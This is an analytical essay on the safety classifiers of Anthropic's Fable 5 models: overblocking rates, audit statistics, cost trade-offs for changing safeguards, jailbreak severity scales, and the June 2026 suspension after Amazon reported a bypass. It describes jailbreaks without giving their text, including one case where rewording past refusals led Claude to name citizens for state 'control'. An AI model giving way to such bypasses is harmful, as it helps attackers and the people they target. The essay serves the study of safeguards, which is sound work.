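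Only one of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards could explain this. One case supports that explanation, since a researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. But Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of the months covered, with a suspension of several weeks in between, and any misuse that was successfully concealed would not appear in the published cases.

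### What attackers can do, and what they are doing

A bug bounty tests whether skilled people can defeat a safeguard. The result depends heavily on what the company pays for and who takes part. Anthropic set up its bounty in 2025 to reward universal jailbreaks, which participants had to demonstrate on a fixed set of test questions. The bounty for Fable 5 produced none, but Anthropic said at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The bounty also didn't rule out narrower techniques, such as the one that Amazon's researchers reported.

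An outsider's report of a jailbreak does not show whether anyone has already used it to cause harm. To find out, the company has to search its logs for earlier uses of the method, and with 30-day retention it can look back only a month. Anthropic also planned to work with specialist firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A listing there shows that a method is circulating but not how many buyers have used it on a dangerous task.

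### Complaints and expert review

Users are the best source on overblocking because they know what they were trying to do. Fable 5 has a "Send feedback" option for reporting it. Complaints can also reveal causes that staff would not think to look for. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when the input was "Hello". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier work, so content that the user did not type can trigger a block. This may explain Famulare's case, since a disease modeller's files probably contain many references to pathogens.

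Complaints give a poor estimate of how often blocks occur, because some users are satisfied with the fallback model's answer and others move to a competitor without complaining. Formal appeals provide better evidence, since someone has to examine each case, but they come mainly from people with the time and patience to file them.

Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to study side-effect reports. The same method can help people who see complaints about a model but not the conversations behind them. These people include outsiders and, where the company has agreed not to store business customers' conversations, its own staff. The figures below are invented and represent 2,000 complaints of every kind about one model, sorted by the user's topic.

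| Topic | Complaints about blocks | Other complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology teaching | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| All other topics | 192 | 1,728 | 1,920 |

The proportional reporting ratio is (48 / 80) / (192 / 1,920) = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Blocks make up six times as large a share of biology teachers' complaints as of everyone else's. The ratio compares shares, so it does not rise merely because teachers are numerous or complain a lot about everything. But it has the same weaknesses here as it does with drugs. A campaign by a teachers' association would inflate it, and a ratio of 6 does not mean that the classifier blocks teachers six times as often as everyone else.

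Expert review of a random sample of blocks gives a much firmer answer. The invented service from earlier receives 10 million requests a day and blocks about 51,000, of which 950 are harmful. If reviewers read 500 of the blocked requests, chosen at random, and judge nine to be harmful, they can be 95% confident that between 0.8% and 3.4% of the day's blocks were correct. A few people could do this in a day and repeat it after every change to the classifier.

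The reviewers need to know the subject, and even then the text may not show whether a block was correct. Anthropic's investigators knew a good deal about the scientists in their biology cases and still did not assert that any of them intended harm. Reviewers should therefore be able to mark a block as undecidable. If they have to call every block correct or mistaken, the measured error rate will partly reflect how suspicious they are.

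### Outside measurements of Fable 5

Anyone with an account can send a model harmless questions and count how many it blocks. Several groups did this with Fable 5 in June 2026 and got very different results.

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, based on early usage data. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release at the highest effort setting, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Most of the tasks that triggered fallbacks were science questions.

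Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions that the testers also ran the model with a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on those subjects. The article also reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The safeguards must therefore have stopped more than a third of the questions. The score on Vals AI's overall index, which covers a broader range of work, fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

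The most detailed test is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned write-up posted online. It used MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, first to Fable 5 and then to Opus 4.8 for comparison. Opus answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. They blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

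The write-up names no author, so nobody vouches for its results. It does list its questions and scripts, so others could have repeated the test while that version of the classifier was running. The broad pattern also fits Anthropic's later announcement that it had cut blocks on elementary biology and medicine by 85%, which implies that there had been many. The finer comparisons are weak. The main finding, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, depends on four questions, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. None of the 15 questions on computer security was blocked, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

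| Measurement | What the testers counted | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early data | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, office work | Benchmark tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis, whole index | Benchmark tasks | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
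| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions in eight chosen subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Graduate-level science questions | At least 38%, implied by the scores |

These figures can all be correct. A session with a fallback counts once, however many requests it contains. If each request had a 0.5% chance of triggering the classifier, independently of the others, about 5% of ten-request sessions would include a fallback. In 50-request sessions, a 0.1% chance per request would give the same result. Long agentic tasks create many chances for the classifier to be triggered, which may be one reason for the high figure on Agents' Last Exam.

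The choice of subjects matters at least as much. The unsigned test's 36% would have been 57% if it had left out mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and zero if it had covered only those three. The type of question matters too, which may be why Vals AI saw near-total refusals on cybersecurity while the MMLU questions passed. MMLU tests knowledge of concepts, whereas Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks Vals AI found most affected, has the model carry out work on a computer.

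An average over all users can hide the fact that some of them have lost the product entirely. Suppose biologists account for 4% of sessions and every one of their sessions triggers a fallback, while the rate for everyone else is 1%. The overall rate is just under 5%. These numbers are invented, but the real situation may be similar, because at launch Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Because this was deliberate, the outside figures measure how often the safeguards fired, not how often they erred by Anthropic's own rule. A company that wants to know which users it is hurting would have to publish rates by profession or subject as well as the average.

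Comparisons over time have the same problem. When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The earlier figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that the rate halved. The index had apparently changed as well, since Fable 5's score on it went from 64.9 to 62. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still found frequent refusals on work close to biology and cybersecurity. In LatchBio's biology tests of the new model, all the long-horizon tasks were refused.

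### Auditing what got through

Outsiders who test a classifier with harmless questions cannot find the harmful requests it misses, and the company has to look for those among all the requests the classifier allowed. The invented service allows about 9.95 million requests a day, 50 of them harmful. Its staff do not know how many are harmful and have to estimate the number by reading samples.

A lab might begin with the 50,000 allowed requests that scored closest to the threshold, where misses are most likely. If it reads a random 1,000 of these and finds one that is harmful, that suggests about 50 misses among the 50,000. An estimate from one case is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from one to about 280.

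About 9.9 million requests remain. The staff read a random 5,000 of them and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the requests is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)^n.

The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of drawing a sample with no harmful requests is very close to 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 requests it is 0.06%, and 0.06% of 9.9 million is about 5,900. The audit is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 5,900 misses in this group, and the upper limit is nearly six times the number of harmful requests the service receives in a day. To bring that limit down to 50, the staff would have to read about 594,000 requests without finding a harmful one. At a minute each, that would take one person about five years.

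The easier part of the audit also covers the less worrying misses, the requests just below the threshold that the classifier nearly caught. A jailbreak that fools the classifier completely ends up among the 9.9 million low-scoring requests. The rule of three also holds only if reviewers recognise harm when they read it. A reviewer who drew one of the Russian buyer's requests for a price quote would probably have marked it harmless.

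An AI reviewer could read all 9.9 million requests, but the rarity of misuse would still be a problem. If the reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, it would raise about 9,900 false alarms a day, and people would have to separate those from a few dozen real cases.

Staff will find more of the misuse a classifier missed per hour if they choose what to read using evidence other than the classifier's score. They can look at accounts that share proxies with banned ones, or at what users do after a refusal. In one case from the September threat report, Claude refused to write a weekly report for an operation linked to Chinese security services, and the user reworded the request until Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". A search for rewording after refusals could find similar cases, but it can't be used to estimate the total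 number of misses, because the sample isn't random and a skilled attacker may never trigger a refusal. A company that wants both to find misses and to estimate an upper limit on their number has to run random audits as well as targeted searches.

### When the company keeps no conversations

Audits and offline monitoring need stored conversations. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic discards their prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic says it still keeps the classifiers' results. It can therefore count how often a bank's requests trigger its safeguards, but it cannot read the requests to check whether the blocks were right or to find misuse the safeguards missed.

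People with something to hide have a reason to prefer a channel that stores nothing, so the missing data are not a random sample of the traffic. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to conceal its content, and its customers continued to reach Claude through such services after Anthropic banned the first accounts. If Anthropic calculated a misuse rate only from stored traffic, the rate could therefore be too low.

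In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to these models and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic promised not to train on the data. Its staff cannot read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log they cannot alter records each access. One stated purpose of retention was to find and reduce false positives, so the retained conversations could have helped reduce wrongful blocks, including for customers who objected to retention.

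Many of them could not accept the condition. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company offered in September, after developing it with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. The conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or stolen customer credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

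This design restores the ability to connect requests across sessions and accounts, which zero retention removes. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts. Those reviewers decide which alerts were false alarms, and unless they share their conclusions, Anthropic cannot measure its monitor's error rate on this traffic or use the mistakes to improve the monitor.

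The arrangement suits customers who are victims, such as a bank whose access keys a criminal has stolen, because the bank wants to catch the intruder. It would fail if the customer were misusing the model or were a reseller profiting from misuse, because the warning would go to those who benefit from the misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the ability to look for patterns across many of those customers' requests, which it had called necessary in June.

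## How strong should the evidence be before a safeguard is changed?

A company that revises a safeguard never has complete evidence, so it has to decide how much is enough. That depends on how much harm it would do by being wrong in each direction.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Call the cost of blocking a legitimate request C_FP and the cost of letting a harmful one through C_miss. Blocking does damage only if the request was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing does damage only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The company should block when allowing would cost more:

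p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the company should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01%. It can therefore be rational to block requests that are almost certainly legitimate, which is the logic behind Anthropic's safety margin.

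The threshold also depends on what happens to a blocked request. When Fable 5 hands a question over to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, so a false positive does less harm than an outright refusal would. Under the rule, that justifies blocking at a lower probability of misuse, so a company that uses this kind of fallback may interrupt more users.

### An exchange rate between the errors

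Companies usually change a setting for all requests at once, so they have to compare totals. The hypothetical service described earlier receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Suppose its staff propose a looser setting that reduces the share of legitimate requests blocked from 0.5% to 0.05% and the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 90%.

| Setting | False positives per day | Misses per day |
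|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 1,000 |
| Looser | about 5,000 | 100 |
| Current | about 50,000 | 50 |

The change would remove 45,000 false positives and add 50 misses, or 900 fewer false positives for each added miss. It is worth making only if the company judges a miss to be less than 900 times as bad as a false positive. Anyone who approves or rejects the change implicitly judges how bad a miss is relative to a false positive.

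The average number of false positives per harmful request stopped can make an overly strict setting look reasonable. The current setting stops 950 harmful requests a day and produces about 50,000 false positives, or 53 for each request stopped. The looser setting would stop 900 of those requests with fewer than six false positives each, while stopping the other 50 adds 900 false positives each. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the company is right to run a classifier but is running it too strictly.

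Published rankings also involve this trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Any score that combines the two weights the error of answering a harmful request against the error of refusing a harmless one, and a hospital and a bank could reasonably want different weights.

The evidence a company needs before loosening a safeguard depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to block a harmless one. Staff don't know in advance how many harmful requests the looser setting would release, so they have to read a sample of what it would let through. If allowing a harmful request is R times as bad as blocking a harmless one, loosening is worthwhile when fewer than about one in R of the released requests is harmful. By the rule of three, reviewers can be 95%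 confident of that after reading about 3 × R requests and finding none harmful. If R is 900, they must read 2,700 requests, which a small team could do in a few days. If R is a million, they must read three million, more than the looser setting would release in two months. Sampling alone therefore can't justify loosening safeguards against the worst harms, and the company needs other evidence, such as tests with harmful requests written by experts.

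### Where the rule strains

The most feared misuse is rare and catastrophic, and nobody can quantify its harm. Nearly everyone who gets a forbidden answer about a pathogen will do nothing with it, but one person might start an epidemic. Suppose the epidemic would be as bad as 10 billion false positives. If one miss in 10,000 leads to it, the average miss is as bad as a million false positives. If one in a million does, the average miss is as bad as 10,000. No available evidence can tell those two probabilities apart, yet the thresholds for blocking that follow from them differ by a factor of 100. The formula's precise result therefore depends on which probability its user assumes.

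A company can set a limit on one kind of error instead of deciding how many false positives it would accept to catch one more jailbreak. For their first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues capped false positives and caught as many jailbreaks as the cap allowed. For catastrophic harm, it makes more sense to decide what the classifier must catch and then reduce false positives as far as that permits. Either limit still implies a tradeoff between the two errors, but the company has at least been open about which error it won't increase to reduce the other.

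The harm from a false positive, C_FP, is also hard to estimate. A student whose question is wrongly blocked loses a minute rewording it, but a security team that cannot get its code checked may release a flaw that criminals later find. A false positive in cybersecurity can therefore lead to the same break-in as a miss. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security researchers that defenders gain more than attackers from vulnerability reports, and gives this as a reason not to block all vulnerability finding. If that view is right, C_FP in this field is far greater than mere annoyance.

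A miss matters to the extent that it gives an attacker help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. After Amazon's researchers reported their bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one exploit demonstration could produce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would have gained almost nothing by getting this help from Fable 5, so the miss would have done almost no harm.

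That reasoning works for one company but fails if the whole industry adopts it. If five companies each argue that the other four already allow a task, all five will allow it, and the harm will be real. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI compared how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models, and concluded that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. One company's stricter filter may therefore add little safety while its own users still bear the full burden of overblocking. This supports common standards more than it supports looser filters.

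Attackers also respond to the change itself. The estimate of 50 extra misses holds only if they keep asking for the same things in the same words. But the looser setting would still block 900 harmful requests a day, and the people making them would look for whatever the company had newly allowed. If they got another 150 requests through, the change would add 200 misses, and it would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than 225 times as bad as a false positive. A sample taken before the change cannot show how attackers will respond to it. Estimates from such a sample also overstate the benefits of tightening, since some of the people blocked will reword their requests or go to another model.

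### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Many safety systems require less evidence for adding a restriction than for removing one. An American drug company can add a warning to a label before the FDA reviews it but needs the agency's approval to remove one. Anthropic has adopted a similar policy for jailbreaks. It will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe ones, such as those attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

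Before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still "generally" fired on harmful and dual-use research. This took several weeks. The announcement reports how far fallbacks fell but not how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders cannot weigh the drop in fallbacks against any increase in missed harmful requests.

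There are two good reasons to require less evidence for tightening a safeguard than for loosening it. A company can reverse a wrongful block later, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon. It will also usually discover wrongful blocks long before it discovers misuse it failed to block, which may stay hidden until somebody has been hurt.

The case for changing a safeguard on weak evidence depends on collecting better evidence soon afterwards. Suppose staff receive a report of a hole in a filter and think there is a 10% chance that it is real. If it is, 20 more harmful requests will get through each day. A crude block would close the hole but also stop 1,000 harmless requests a day. On average, the block would stop two harmful requests a day, or one for every 500 harmless ones. A company that considers missing a harmful request 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should therefore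 act before anyone has confirmed the report. If the hole does not exist, the block will stop 3,000 harmless requests if tests reveal the mistake and the company lifts it after three days, but 365,000 in a year if nobody runs the tests.

Critics of precaution doubt that temporary restrictions will be lifted, because the people a restriction harms are hard to see. A successful attack has victims, news coverage and perhaps a congressional hearing, while a student who got a weaker answer may never know what the better one would have been. Staff who expect blame for allowing misuse but not for overblocking will leave a temporary restriction in place. Drug regulators have long faced the same imbalance. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drugs the agency had approved and not one about its failure to approve a drug.

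The Fable 5 record supports this worry only in part. Anthropic gave no date for reducing the false positives that its June cyber classifier had added, or for letting legitimate penetration testers through. But it narrowed the biology filter within two months and the cyber filter in September. Unlike the FDA, Anthropic loses customers when it blocks too much, which pushes it to loosen its safeguards. That pressure is strongest when the blocked users are many or spend a lot, so a small group such as toxicologists may wait much longer than programmers. A provisional restriction would serve them better if it expired on a fixed date unless someone showed it was still needed.

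The harm from a quick restriction also depends on its breadth. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect stop all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic's own safety margin also blocks users on very little evidence, but the two cases differ under the cost-ratio rule. Withdrawing a model turns every legitimate request to it into a false positive, whereas a targeted classifier, like the one Anthropic built that June, affects far fewer.

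### The argument for broad filters at launch

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost all biology questions, and to narrow it afterwards. Its reasoning, explained in August 2026, starts from the claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities in this field that are unavailable anywhere else. If so, the objection that other models would help anyway does not apply, and the harm from any misuse the filter misses counts in full. The claim rests on Anthropic's own tests, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its product's dangers to the people who regulate it.

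Anthropic also argues that some people want help with biological or chemical weapons and know how to disguise their requests. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such requests are easy to disguise because legitimate research can look alarming. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. This evidence shows that a threat exists, but gives little indication of how often anyone would ask a public chatbot for help. States with their own laboratories also need a chatbot less than most attackers do.

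A precise classifier plausibly takes time to build, because developers have to write detailed rules, train the classifier on them and make it hard to jailbreak. But that doesn't explain all of the overblocking. Anyone who had tried a few questions from a school biology course would have seen the filter block them. Anthropic says it knew there would be many false positives, so at launch it already had evidence that it needed a better filter but didn't yet have one.

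Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months", which fits the dates. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and the narrower biology classifier followed 59 days later, on August 7. The government's order kept anyone outside the company from using the model for 19 of those days, so releasing it with the broad filter gave the public about 40 more days of access than waiting would have. This estimate is rough because the dispute with the government may have slowed the biology work, and Anthropic might have finished that work sooner if the model had still been unreleased.

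Compared with a delay, the policy is hard to fault. Programmers and lawyers got the new model early, and biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway. Almost nobody was worse off, except customers who paid for Fable 5 and found that it would not do their work. But Anthropic could also have tried to exempt school-level biology from the start, or given vetted biologists access on the first day, as it did for some security organisations with Mythos 5. Anthropic would probably answer that an exemption works only as well as the classifier can recognise what is exempt, which it could not yet do. Vetting is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

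Once the model is out, the company also can no longer defend a broad filter by comparing it with a delayed release. It is now choosing between that filter and the best narrower one it could build, and it needs to justify each further week of overblocking. In August, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

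Security professionals have objected that the broad cyber filter mostly obstructs defenders. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports widespread frustration over blocked defensive work. Its author ran into the filter while using Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks. The filter may hinder skilled attackers less. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. The institute's testers are among the best in the world, so ordinary criminals could not necessarily do the same, but the result suggests that a broad filter's benefit comes mainly from stopping less capable attackers.

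### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Acting quickly on severe reports requires a way to tell which ones are severe. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed completely about how much one bypass mattered. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

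Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model gives many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack the method works on, and a method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known method into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public jailbreak gets the top score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

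The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes published examples, including a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a database attack that any common tutorial explains, rated CJS-0.

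Assessors may raise the calculated level if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. Some discretion is necessary because adding the scores lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. A secret method that finds one devastating flaw would get no points for breadth or discoverability and could end up with a modest total. The ban on lowering the level protects against a company playing down its own problem, but it also prevents assessors from correcting the level when the formula overstates the danger of a harmless jailbreak.

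A jailbreak's severity level can still fall when an assessor scores it again later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing. A safeguard built around a severe jailbreak can therefore stop being justified, and the company will notice only if someone repeats the scoring.

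The bypass that Amazon reported would seem to rate CJS-0 on this scale, because Anthropic had found that weaker public models could do everything in the report, which suggests a capability gain of about zero. Yet Anthropic had closed the bypass with a classifier that it knew would block more legitimate programming. The scale measures only the harm from leaving a jailbreak open, not the false positives that a fix would cause. A company needs both figures to decide whether to tighten a safeguard, and in this case Anthropic also had to satisfy a government.

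CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, on June 26. The two schemes overlap on three.

| Aspect of the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what it makes possible | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks it works for | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
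| Whether it survives long conversations and agentic work | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack takes many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after one answer may not get an attacker far. CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works across fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. But CNAS gives no scoring formula, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree on the overall severity.

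The larger difference is that, under the CNAS proposal, two US agencies would assess the evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. The government would then match its response to the risk, from having the developer patch the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would cause no false positives.

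Both schemes resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 rating of software flaws that Anthropic cites as a model. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduces risk no more than choosing at random. Security teams now also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more context.

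The same problem could arise with jailbreaks, because scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability are only guesses about future use. An AI company can check those guesses against its logs, which makers of ordinary software usually can't do. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A good patch for the kind of software flaw that CVSS scores causes little disruption for legitimate users, so it makes sense to fix the worst flaws first and keep going. Closing a jailbreak, however, often blocks legitimate work, so some minor ones may not be worth closing.

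A severity score is also only as trustworthy as the person who assigns it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers. They support Anthropic's scale and want similar scales for biological and chemical weapons, with published criteria and a way to appeal to an independent expert.

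By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar rating, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The CVSS-style rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared rating would make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak trivial when another calls it critical. Companies would still have an incentive to understate severity, because the Forum's members make the models being rated.

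## What happens when a safeguard is tightened after reported misuse?

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had about a day to decide how seriously to take a report about Fable 5, and there was no agreed severity scale.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday, according to press accounts collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got the model to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House had asked for its opinion of the model.

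The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and hadn't been told before then of a national security threat. The accounts could both be true, since officials also described hours of discussion, and Amodei argued over several calls that the bypass was narrow. But nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by then the company could comply only by withdrawing the model.

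The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included no specifics of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems.

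Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a classifier to catch the behaviour it described. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic reported that in the remaining cases anything the model reveals is too vague to help an attacker. It published no figure for the added false positives, so outsiders can't weigh them against the improvement in blocking.

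Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who attributed the decision to lift the restrictions to a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the chance that they reach people the export rules are supposed to exclude. In a letter to Anthropic seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick noted the company's agreement to report malicious activity to the government and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

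### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a weakness. The public accounts identify no victim and no attacker who had used it.

Anthropic mainly argued that weaker public models could produce the same results, and added that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research, agreed. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she considered the output ordinary defensive work: finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. Dozens of other practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". These experts are not entirely independent, since Anthropic gave Moussouris her copy of the research, and people who defend networks for a living had their own reasons to want the model back. But anyone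 with the report can easily check their central claim by giving the same code to another model.

People familiar with Amazon's side gave Axios a less innocent account of the problem (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They said the concern centred on proofs of concept, code that shows how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand what to repair, but Anthropic's scope for Fable 5 lists exploit writing as high-risk dual use. The model had therefore done something close to what the filter is meant to stop, even if this instance was harmless.

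The officials based their case more on the capabilities of the model behind the filter than on what the bypass had produced. One said other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Anthropic largely agrees about the capability. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the filter is all that keeps the public from using those abilities, a breach within three days is alarming regardless of what it let out, and the comparison with weaker models does not address that risk.

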